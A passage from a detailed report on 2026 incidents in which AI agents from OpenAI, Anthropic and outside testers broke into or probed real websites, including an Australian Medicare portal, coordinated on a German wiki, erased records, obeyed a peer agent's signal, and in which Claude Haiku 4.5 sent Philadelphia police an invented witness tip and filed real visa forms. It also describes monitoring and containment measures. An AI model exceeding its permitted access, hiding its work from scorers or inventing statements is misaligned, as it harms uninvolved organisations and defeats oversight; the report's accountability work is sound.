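The organizations that the models broke into never agreed to take part in the tests, and the intrusions could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. The Record asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any victim was considering legal action or whether law enforcement had contacted them, but none responded.

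### Changes to outside testing

Irregular disabled the evaluation and reviewed its logs. It has promised to have people examine more of what models do during tests and to set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each test's setup with the client and to recheck fictional names before every run, since someone may register a matching domain after the engineers choose a name. Irregular also plans to publish a white paper on safe testing, but in August it gave no release date.

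These measures address the known faults, but outsiders can do little to check them. Woodward told The Record that the post includes no dates for the corrections, no names of the people responsible and no criteria for judging whether they worked. He also noted that Irregular explains the matching name in three ways: as an oversight, as the result of an obscure domain, and as something new registrations can cause. Rechecking names over time would directly solve only the last problem.

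Irregular's hacking tests are hard to monitor because the tests themselves consist of suspicious activity, which constantly sets off any monitor that looks for attacks. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that Irregular should have solved this problem before selling its services. When a test is meant to be offline, software can more simply check for connections to outside addresses. Any such connection is a fault, whether or not the model is attacking anything, so the software doesn't need to interpret the model's actions.

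The AISI tests in which Mythos 5 misbehaved required internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also exceeded its limits in these tests, and OpenAI reports that it accounted for two of the 19 events AISI identified. In one, it used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed. In the other, it made a server containing attack files reachable from the internet, though the setup did not work. AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the open internet, and it thinks this omission may have contributed.

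AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular took far longer. AISI also published the number of events, the models involved and the times of detection. This suggests that a tester can allow internet access and still catch problems early, although the agents had already acted outside the permitted networks by the time AISI detected them.

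On August 4, OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers, which would cover who approves internet access and reduced safeguards, when a test must stop, and how quickly a tester must report an incident. Anthropic had gone further by the end of August, requiring partners to verify isolation before each evaluation. Google has said only that Irregular changed its testing processes.

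Better practice at one contractor will not solve the problem, because incidents also occurred during an evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events during that outside alignment evaluation in October 2026. Agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but did not reach any private data.

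## Agents on government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada

The agents that turned up on government websites in May and June 2026 seem to have had research questions to answer, on subjects such as medical spending, school bullying and divorces before the First World War. When they couldn't get what they needed from a website, some tried to attack it. The models in Irregular's tests, by contrast, were told to hack something but hacked the wrong target.

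The cases vary widely in severity, though headlines tended to call them all hacking. OpenAI's agents read public data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Agents also tried to break into one American and one Canadian government site, apparently without success. The only government site in AP's timeline that an agent is known to have breached is an Australian portal for Medicare statistics.

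### The Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that administers it, also runs the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where anyone can generate reports on the use of Medicare services and spending on medicines. Ortutay reports that the website's data are totals for health spending and drug subsidies.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach to reporters in New York, according to a transcript dated September 24 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He said that on June 18 OpenAI's research team was using an internal model to research public spending on medicines over the internet. When websites repeatedly blocked the agent, he said, it "didn't accept no for an answer" and looked for other ways to get the information.

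In November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on them, the agent first tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare portal and got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. eastern Australian time on June 19, which was still June 18 in the United States.

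Information Age reports that the model ran without the safeguards that public models usually have. The usual reason for removing safeguards in hacking tests doesn't apply to a question about health spending.

OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. The "non-public files" Albanese mentioned therefore seem to have been mainly the website's own software.

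OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence the model read patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to return. Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed and there was no sign of a wider breach of Services Australia's network, though the investigation was still under way.

Other Australian agencies were also involved. Albanese said OpenAI's agents had tried to hack four government websites and had succeeded with one. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) more cautiously described the other three systems as "potentially compromised" while investigators were still checking them.

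### Whether the agent hacked the portal

Some security experts doubted that the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the portal's code. The site had required no login for more than a decade before an upgrade in March 2025. The upgrade added a login page but also let guests in automatically, and the site's code sent anyone who wanted Medicare statistics to the guest entrance.

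On this reading, the agent may simply have gone where the website directed it. The archived code also pointed to innocent explanations for two of Albanese's other claims. The portal had already published the names of internal files, and it saved a temporary image on the server whenever a visitor requested a chart, which might account for the files the agent wrote. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the reporter it was unclear whether this would count as a hack in the normal sense.

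These were reasonable doubts in September, when neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs or described its technique. OpenAI's email, which became public later, resolves most of them. It is consistent with the archived code in that the agent needed no password. But it also describes the agent making a server carry out instructions, which goes well beyond opening a page as a guest. The test file that the model created and read back does not match an automatic chart image either. Services Australia staff also confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

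The portal was poorly protected, but the agent's operators still should not have allowed what it did. The agent had made the test file itself, so the file could not have held any information about medical spending. Hackers often create such a file to check whether they can write to a server, and the agent was probably checking how much control it had.

### The late disclosure

The breach happened more than three months before Albanese announced it. The table lists the main steps in Australian time, based on Information Age and the transcript of the prime minister's press conference.

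| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw and report it to Australia's national cybersecurity center | 88 |
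| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | Albanese announces it | 97 |

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and had then sent the news to a mailbox that Services Australia uses to collect security tips from the public. He raised both complaints with Sam Altman by phone before the press conference. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

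An outside researcher who notices a flaw in a government website would normally write to such an address. OpenAI's position was different because its own model had already used the flaw to get into the server. OpenAI made that clear in the email, but a company that can reach a prime minister by phone could also have called someone senior at Services Australia.

OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend". It attributed the pace of disclosure mainly to the scale of the search. The security team found the breach in a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs, and a spokesperson told Martin that the company needed to verify each case and expected the review to take months.

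That could explain why OpenAI didn't find the breach until August, but it doesn't explain as well why 29 days passed between August 12 and the email. Within four days of finding the first signs in its records, Anthropic contacted the organizations its models had broken into, though it had far fewer runs to check. On August 26, when Services Australia still didn't know about the breach, OpenAI published its long reports on the Hugging Face attack.

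The delay left the portal open to the same attack. Services Australia could still confirm the flaw on September 15, so for almost three months anyone else who found it could have used it. OpenAI knew about the flaw for at least four weeks of that time.

The government was also slow to respond. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, and the security team first read it at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, during its daily check of the mailbox. Staff began validating the report on Monday. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

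Still, OpenAI told no one in the government for the first 83 of the 97 days. Albanese set up a task force to examine, among other things, whether existing procedures could handle incidents caused by AI.

### How Transluce found the agents' traces

On September 23 (September 24 in Australia), Transluce published evidence that agents had attacked other public data sources. Its researchers had no access to OpenAI's logs and worked from records the agents had left on a link-checking website.

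The website, urlquery.net, is a security service that opens web pages on its own computers and reports what it finds. An agent with limited internet access can submit the address of a page it can't open and read the result. Many of the scans are public, so the agents were also leaving a public record of their requests.

For *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues collected about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents. The first case they consider strong is from March 6, when an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally sent a small program of its own through the scanner. Thousands of requests from mid-April onward used the same technique.

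Agents moved from getting around access limits to trying to break into three sites: the University of New Mexico's digital library on May 25 and 26, the public statistics site Data USA on May 28, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on June 20 and 21. They tried several standard attacks, such as putting database commands into a search or requesting files outside the public folders. The agents made only a few attempts at each site. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any had worked, but could not rule it out because some scans are private and agents may have used other routes.

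Transluce thought its Australian case probably overlapped with the one Albanese had announced, but the dates don't quite match. The agent that entered the Medicare portal had given up on the Institute of Health and Welfare by early on June 19, at least a day before the attempts Transluce found. Either that agent came back or, more likely, several agents with similar questions ran into the same obstacles.

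In the records, agents appear to become more aggressive over time. In November they mostly looked things up, by March they were working around restrictions, and in May and June they tried to hack. Cable and colleagues write that this is consistent with agents learning the behavior over one or more training runs but doesn't prove it. The November evidence is the weakest because those requests were simpler and may have come from different agents. Harder questions in later months could also have produced this pattern without any learning.

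### The link to OpenAI

Transluce connected two of its three cases to OpenAI through an earlier discovery on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective then found roughly 17,000 agent-written posts there. They published their findings on September 4 after rebuilding deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

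The agents had been using the wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. When somebody began deleting their pages, one agent noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order and suggested a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ. The technology site TechSpot listed evidence pointing to OpenAI: the agents used names in OpenAI's style, and the wiki had received requests from ChatGPT's web-fetching tool, traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and visits from internet addresses that OpenAI owns. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on September 5 and admitted not having disclosed it publicly.

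This gave other investigators something to compare new findings against. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Within hours of the first news report, he was sharing sites that the report hadn't mentioned. He belongs to the online group Swarmchasers, which by September 10 believed it had traced agents to at least 14 websites.

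Transluce made a similar comparison and found that the agents that attacked Data USA and the Australian institute had the same targets as the wiki agents, used similar tactics and were active at the same time. Much of the traffic on the link scanner also collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. Cable and colleagues found no equally direct connection for the University of New Mexico.

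OpenAI largely accepted the findings. A spokesperson told Martin that much of the activity in the Transluce report seemed to overlap with cases the company was already investigating. OpenAI had contacted the two American organizations and was in touch with the Australian government. It was still prioritizing the most serious incidents while extending its review to milder ones, such as agents spamming websites.

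### US government websites

On September 25, two days after that report, OpenAI announced that its models had used SEC websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. The information was public, and OpenAI found no evidence of a compromise or a vulnerability. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems without anyone intending it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

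Transluce's finding from the same day was more serious and involved the Civil Rights Data Collection, a public database of school statistics that the Education Department's civil rights office runs. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) carried AP's report on it, and Transluce published the details five days later.

On June 17, agents sent the database more than 200,000 requests, an average of more than two per second. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found one crude attack among these requests, in which an agent added a database command to an ordinary request to try to get past the site's filters. In the 40 seconds before the attack, agents had sent a series of strange values where the site expected a state's number. The researchers didn't have the agents' chains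 of thought, so they couldn't tell what these values were for.

But they could work out what the agents were trying to find, because the requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public Google benchmark that tests how well a model finds obscure facts online. The question was which of four southern states had the most school counselors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18. It was unrelated to hacking, and the figures were already public.

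The Education Department said it had seen no effect on its services. If OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack, they obtained no information from it that wasn't available through normal use of the website.

Cable and colleagues also found agents using "aggressive tactics short of hacking" on many other American sites, including those of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the SEC, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and state agencies in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. Some of the agents broke the sites' published rules on use. The researchers found no case of agents obtaining non-public information.

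A separate investigation by Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, reached a similar result. It traced OpenAI agents to 55 sites between March and September 20, according to Smalley (2026) in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*. The sites included the FBI's database of crime statistics, the CDC, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data were public, but the agents also tried to create accounts, find exposed configuration files and route their requests through other services.

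Asymmetric also found evidence that agents had tried to erase records. Erasing records is more worrying than collecting public data because it makes the agents harder to catch, but the attempts don't necessarily mean that the agents had aims beyond their tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face hid some of their work because they expected a scorer to penalize it, and agents answering a benchmark question might have tried to erase records for the same reason.

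*OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) describes activity that reportedly intensified over three months. When agents read data at this scale, a small archive or statistics office may struggle to serve its ordinary visitors, even if every page is public.

### Library and Archives Canada

The Canadian case and the Education Department requests were found in a second set of records, from the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt. The archive lets people ask it to save a page immediately, and agents had used this feature to fetch data much as they used the link scanner.

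On May 28 and June 9, the archive recorded 899 requests to the collection search of Library and Archives Canada, the federal agency that keeps the country's historical records. The agents were looking for information about divorces between 1905 and 1911. Cable and colleagues classified 13 of the requests (about 1.4%) as attacks, which they described as rudimentary and apparently unsuccessful.

Transluce reported the attempts to the Canadian government on September 28. The government said it was aware of reports of suspected AI activity and had seen no sign that anyone had compromised its systems, according to Ortutay. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing, but neither accepted nor denied responsibility in that statement.

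Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI either, but it wrote that the tactics were consistent with activity it had attributed to the company in the same period, including using the Portuguese archive, searching for obscure facts and probing for weaknesses. Agents also attacked Data USA on May 28, the first of the two dates of the Canadian attempts.

### How strong the attributions are

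Agents are hard to identify when they fetch pages through a go-between service, such as a scanner or an archive, because the requests come from the service's address, which does not identify the company behind the agent. Investigators then have to rely on the contents and timing of the requests.

| Target | Date (2026) | Result | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico library | May 25–26 | Attack apparently failed | No direct link |
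| Data USA | May 28 | Attack apparently failed | Matches the wiki agents |
| Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | Attack apparently failed | Similar tactics only |
| US Education Department | June 17 | Attack failed | Tags beginning with "oai" |
| Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | Agent got in | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June 20–21 | Attack apparently failed | Matches the wiki agents |

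The Medicare case is the most certain because OpenAI has the agent's records and has admitted what it did. Visits from a company's own internet addresses, like those on the wiki, are also strong evidence because an outsider can't easily fake them.

The evidence linking the Education Department requests to OpenAI is fairly good. More than 10,000 of them carried a tag beginning with "oai", a common abbreviation for OpenAI, and 99.6% of those used search terms that fit the benchmark question. A hoax seems unlikely, although anyone could have added the tag, because the hoaxer would have had to tag thousands of requests about school counselors and rely on someone finding them in a Portuguese archive. The benchmark question shows what the task was but not which company ran it, because the benchmark is public.

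Shared tactics are much weaker evidence of a single source, because different models given the same kind of question may come up with the same workarounds. The timing also fits a single source, since all the dated attacks in the table fell between May 24 and June 22, when agents were active on the wiki. But the investigators were looking for activity that resembled the wiki agents, so they were more likely to find cases that fit.

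Volunteers working with Transluce later found that models from developers other than OpenAI had tried to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency while taking benchmarks, according to an October 14 post in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*. The models were MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5. The volunteers did not establish that any of them had succeeded. If several companies' models behave this way, tactics alone cannot show that OpenAI's agents were behind the Canadian attempts.

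This finding also bears on AP's question about control. A properly sealed sandbox can stop a hacking test from reaching other people's servers, but an agent that looks things up online has to reach those servers to do its job. OpenAI moved toward this view in September. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the July attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. That explanation fits the Medicare breach better than a failure of containment does.

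### Cases reported since October

On October 16, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of them "critical" and did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. As in the Medicare case, affected organizations could have waited months for an explanation.

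Transluce's volunteers have also found cases they can't link to any company. In one, agents appeared to be searching historical newspapers in five archives through the same link scanner. In another, an agent was trying to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult public benchmark, about a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. It analyzed the recording with public web services and split its code across 42 web addresses. The volunteers list the model and its operator as unknown.

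## An Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police

Late on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police website to report a made-up memory of a person near the scene of an unsolved killing. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small Anthropic model, and it was doing routine tasks on the web at the time. It sent the tip through a form that anyone can fill in, whereas the agents on government websites had tried to get past restrictions.

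The tip is one of several cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on October 9. Anthropic did not name the organizations involved, but the police department identified itself the same day.

### A task the model set itself

Anthropic had given the model the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model had to look at a page, think of something a visitor might do there, such as looking up a museum's opening hours, and do it. This was probably meant to produce practice or test material for web agents, though news reports simply call it a test.

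One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the police department launched to collect tips about open homicide cases. The page was about one killing and included a tip form. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Claude submitted the form at about 11:30 p.m.

Claude wrote that it might have information and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description" around the street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Anthropic points out that the page gave no description of the perpetrator, so Claude had no description to match and had invented the sighting.

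Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The company acknowledges that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Novaknown's headline implies that Claude broke the rule about destructive submissions, which is debatable. Most people would consider a false witness statement harmful, since it could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. But in computing, "destructive" usually refers to deleting or damaging data, and a model could have read the rule that way.

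The rules were too loose for a model visiting random pages, because many pages have forms that send a message to a real person. If one page in 5,000 had a form that goes to the police, a court or a hospital, a model that visited 20,000 pages would come across about four such forms.

Still, loose rules don't explain why the model lied. Nobody had asked it to pose as a witness, and it could have picked a harmless task on the same page, such as finding the date of the killing. Claude chose the goal itself in Philadelphia, whereas in the hacking tests people chose the goal and the models went wrong in how they pursued it.

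The tip is not much evidence that Claude had an agenda of its own. It was one example task among many, and nothing suggests Claude was trying to influence the investigation. The wording reads like a generic answer to the question on the form. From the text alone, we can't tell whether the model thought about the people who might read it.

### The police response

The website recorded the tip, but the email that should have alerted police went to spam, and nobody investigated. Anthropic found the submission in its own logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives that date, and the AP story that Fortune carried gives the day as Wednesday, which was October 7. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore,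 2026) gives October 8.

The police then searched the site's records and found the tip. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met with Anthropic representatives after learning what had happened.

In its statement, the department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable and told Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. The delay was closer to three months. Most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so faster notification alone would have shortened it by little more than a week.

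The department also said it treats tips as possible leads and checks them before acting. It said its safeguards limited the effect of the false tip but did not make it less serious for an AI system to present invented information as a witness's. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers," the statement said, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

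The police are right that the harm was small, but a spam filter stopped the tip before investigators could check it. A filter that catches a vague message from an AI model might also catch one from a nervous witness. If a detective had read the tip, it would probably have wasted some time and led nowhere, because it identified nobody. A tip with an invented name or license plate could have done more damage. According to Landymore, the department was also alarmed that automated tools might add to its backlog of tips.

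### Twenty visa applications

In the second case of form submission, a model submitted forms on what Anthropic describes only as a government site, when it should have stopped before the last step. The New York Times identified the site as the State Department's and the forms as visa applications, according to Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026).

All 20 applications were for nonimmigrant visas, which cover temporary stays such as tourism or study. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one was submitted in May and 19 in August, and that the government had not processed any of them when they came to light. The applications were incomplete and were submitted after the practice environments failed to load, according to Cross (2026) in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*.

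The model made two mistakes. It switched to the real form when a practice form wouldn't open, and then submitted it. Submitting the practice form would have harmed nobody, and filling in the real one without submitting it would have done little harm.

The timing is awkward for Anthropic because 19 of the 20 applications came in August, after the company had announced that its models had broken into three organizations and while it was tightening its hacking tests. The new precautions evidently did not prevent these submissions, which came from a form-filling exercise rather than a hacking test.

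### The rest of the October 9 report

Anthropic sorts the behavior it found into four categories. The table is based on Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한 모델 행동 보고서* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report.

| Behavior | Models | Example | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a software flaw to run commands on a server | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 | Ran a calculation on a university's server | Search and science benchmarks, internal tests |
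| Submitting a sensitive form | Haiku 4.5, an unreleased research model | The false police tip | The OSWorld and Odysseys tests, internal use |
| Reaching data behind an access token or a fee | Mythos 5 | Used a token found on a local government's map site | Humanity's Last Exam, internal use |
| Using link shorteners to get around a limit in its web tool | Opus 5, Mythos 5 and others | Shortened addresses that were too long for the tool | First noticed inside Anthropic |

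In the university case, Anthropic had assigned Claude Mythos Preview a scientific analysis. The model needed a public tool hosted by the university, but got an error when it tried to use it. It then exploited a weakness in the university's software to do the calculation there. Anthropic learned of the link shortener activity from outside as well, when the operator of one such service, da.gd, reported it.

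Anthropic says these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September. That seems fair given the consequences known so far. But the Claude models ran commands on somebody else's server without permission, as OpenAI's agent did on the Australian Medicare portal, and in both cases the models were trying to answer research questions. Claude models did this in tests including DeepSearchQA, the benchmark that Transluce matched to the requests on the US Education Department's site. Tests that ask for obscure facts therefore seem to bring out similar behavior in models from different companies.

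Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's view of the severity because the company withheld names and details, both to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organizations' systems and because the organizations had asked it to. These are good reasons, though they are stronger for a server with an unrepaired flaw than for a web form.

Anthropic describes most of the behavior as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. This fits the visa applications, the university server and the map site, where something had blocked the model. The police tip was different because the form worked, no restriction blocked Claude, and it could have completed its assignment honestly on that page or another one. A model trained to stop when blocked might still have sent the tip.

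The false tip was closer to a failure of honesty and judgment than to reward hacking, which Anthropic also discusses. The model filled in a form without regard for whether its answer was true or what it might cause. Reward hacking doesn't fit because there was no loophole to exploit.

### A small, older model

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, nine months before the tip. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes it as part of the company's "small, fast model class" and particularly good at coding and using computers. Anthropic now describes it as an earlier-generation model, and the current model of that size is Haiku 5.5. The research model in the other form-submission case was also not one of the company's most advanced models.

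Most of the earlier cases involved strong models or models with reduced safeguards, often in tests of how well they could hack. Guarding the most capable systems more closely would not be enough to prevent incidents like the police tip, which took very little ability. Any agent that can read a page and fill in a form could have sent it, including the cheap models that businesses use for large volumes of routine work.

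In the table, the smaller models submitted forms they should not have, while the Mythos models found technical ways around restrictions. This may mean that more capable models still make mistakes, but of a different kind. There are too few cases to be confident, and the models were doing different tasks.

The incident also fits neither of the readings in AP's timeline well. It wasn't a case of poor security, because Anthropic had deliberately connected the model to the internet and the police had meant the form to be open to the public. The model didn't escape anyone's control either, since it did roughly what Anthropic had set it up to do, though its instructions were bad and its judgment was worse. The New York Times described the agents as "acting on their own", which is accurate in that no person approved the submission, but a person had decided that no approval was needed.

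### How Anthropic found the cases and what it is changing

Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing test transcripts, a search that began with its July incidents. According to Park, the company started with hacking tests that should have had no internet access, then moved on to tests that had access by design. When it found nothing else as serious as the summer's incidents, it looked for milder behavior. It is now checking lower-risk transcripts, records of employees' use of Claude, and training environments connected to the internet. As far as the company knows, none of the cases involved customer data or its internal systems.

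The tip took so long to find partly because of the order of the search. The monitor Anthropic introduced in August looks for models that try to leave a test environment or get online unexpectedly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did neither. The transcript check Anthropic described that month looked for faults in sandboxes and covered models it had not yet released, whereas Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since the previous autumn.

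In a network log, the tip would look like any other visit to a web page. To catch it, a monitor would have to read the message and recognize that a language model can't have seen anyone on a street in Philadelphia. Blocking all web forms would be simpler, but search boxes are usually forms too, so an agent could then do little on the web. Anthropic could instead have required approval for any message addressed to a person.

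The company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This will prevent more false tips from those tests, but it also limits what the company can test. Park explains that developers normally run web-search benchmarks on the real internet because a realistic copy is hard to build, and that a company has to test its model the same way to compare it with others. Testers may run each task hundreds or thousands of times, which is also how they notice rare behavior. With the internet off, Anthropic loses some of its chances to see such behavior before its customers do.

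The company is also changing its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior". It thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. The visa and police cases suggest that a model should stop if the practice site doesn't load, and should never send a false message to a real organization.

Anthropic doesn't expect instructions to be enough, because people give Claude ambiguous tasks every day. It plans to rely on several layers of protection, including alignment training and automated classifiers. Those layers matter most outside its tests, because turning off the internet for internal evaluations doesn't restrict the agents its customers run on live websites.

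Some of the affected sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, so Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The disclosures prompted the White House to order AI companies to report such incidents, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

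## OpenAI's wider review, paused training and a delayed model

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models, rebuilt much of the environment where it tests them, and held back a model it had planned to release in October. It announced most of its repairs on August 18 and gave more detail in its two reports of August 26. On September 20, another agent got online from an environment OpenAI had meant to seal.

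### Isolation and monitoring

The July agents had no direct internet connection and got out through a package server they shared, so many of the repairs in OpenAI's technical report deal with indirect routes. The company began shortening the list of outside addresses that its research machines may contact, and restricting or replacing the services they share. Risky code written by a model must now run inside a virtual machine with two separate layers of network controls, so that a flaw in one layer isn't enough to let an agent out. OpenAI wrote that even if agents took over a whole cluster, there should be "minimal, if any, paths outward".

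OpenAI also extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, which had not covered the July tests. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covers any use with tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the monitoring works. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power the further a case goes. The investigators check the model's available reasoning and its actions for data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

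Most activity goes only through the detectors that use little computing power. Even so, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

### The 30-minute rule

The most severe alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, before the rule existed, responders saw no need to stop the agents.

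On July 19, the agents read OpenAI's store of passwords more than two and a half hours after the alert. A pause within 30 minutes, as the rule requires, would have prevented that.

OpenAI's monitoring would have helped less in a faster attack. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity, and responders have another 30 minutes to decide what to do, so an agent could have an hour to act. On July 11, agents took less than half an hour to go from uploading a malicious dataset to sharing Hugging Face's credentials on the message board. OpenAI is working on systems that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody responds to the alert.

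The company is also specifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. This matters because the people who restarted the tests in July didn't know about the message board.

### Training agents to stop

Isolation and monitoring don't change the model's own tendencies, so OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that check how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If the bakery's server in the earlier example were switched off, an agent could earn a reward for reporting this instead of searching for the scorer's copy of the flag.

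The grader has to know which tasks are broken, and even ExploitGym's creators couldn't always tell. A model might also learn to give up on tasks that are merely hard, and customers pay for persistence. Anthropic faced this choice with Mythos 5 and now regrets leaving out the training on limits.

Other new training is meant to teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources, such as the GO message that prompted an agent to continue attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI also wants agents to keep to their original task and permissions when they come across exposed credentials or persuasive peers. OpenAI promises in its technical report to set thresholds for acting on misbehavior during training. The worst behavior would lead to immediate containment, while OpenAI could correct milder problems during the run or before the next one.

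### What OpenAI paused

Journalists usually count two pauses, one in the summer and one in the autumn. The summer pause consisted of several overlapping pauses that covered different work and ended at different times.

| What OpenAI paused | When | What ended it, or was meant to |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced research models running code or using internet tools | From late July | OpenAI reviewed each kind of work separately |
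| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks from late July | Tighter security, practice attacks and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 26 | Evidence from smaller runs that models behaved and safeguards worked |
| Work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules | From August 7 | Moving each job to a more secure environment |
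| Training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models | Late September to October 23 | New containment and training without internet access |

The two-week pause in the second row got the most attention. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development for safety reasons. Other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI seems to have announced the pause only after it ended.

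OpenAI restricted Astra for a different reason. On August 7, it said it could not rule out that this upcoming model had "critical" hacking ability. That is the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

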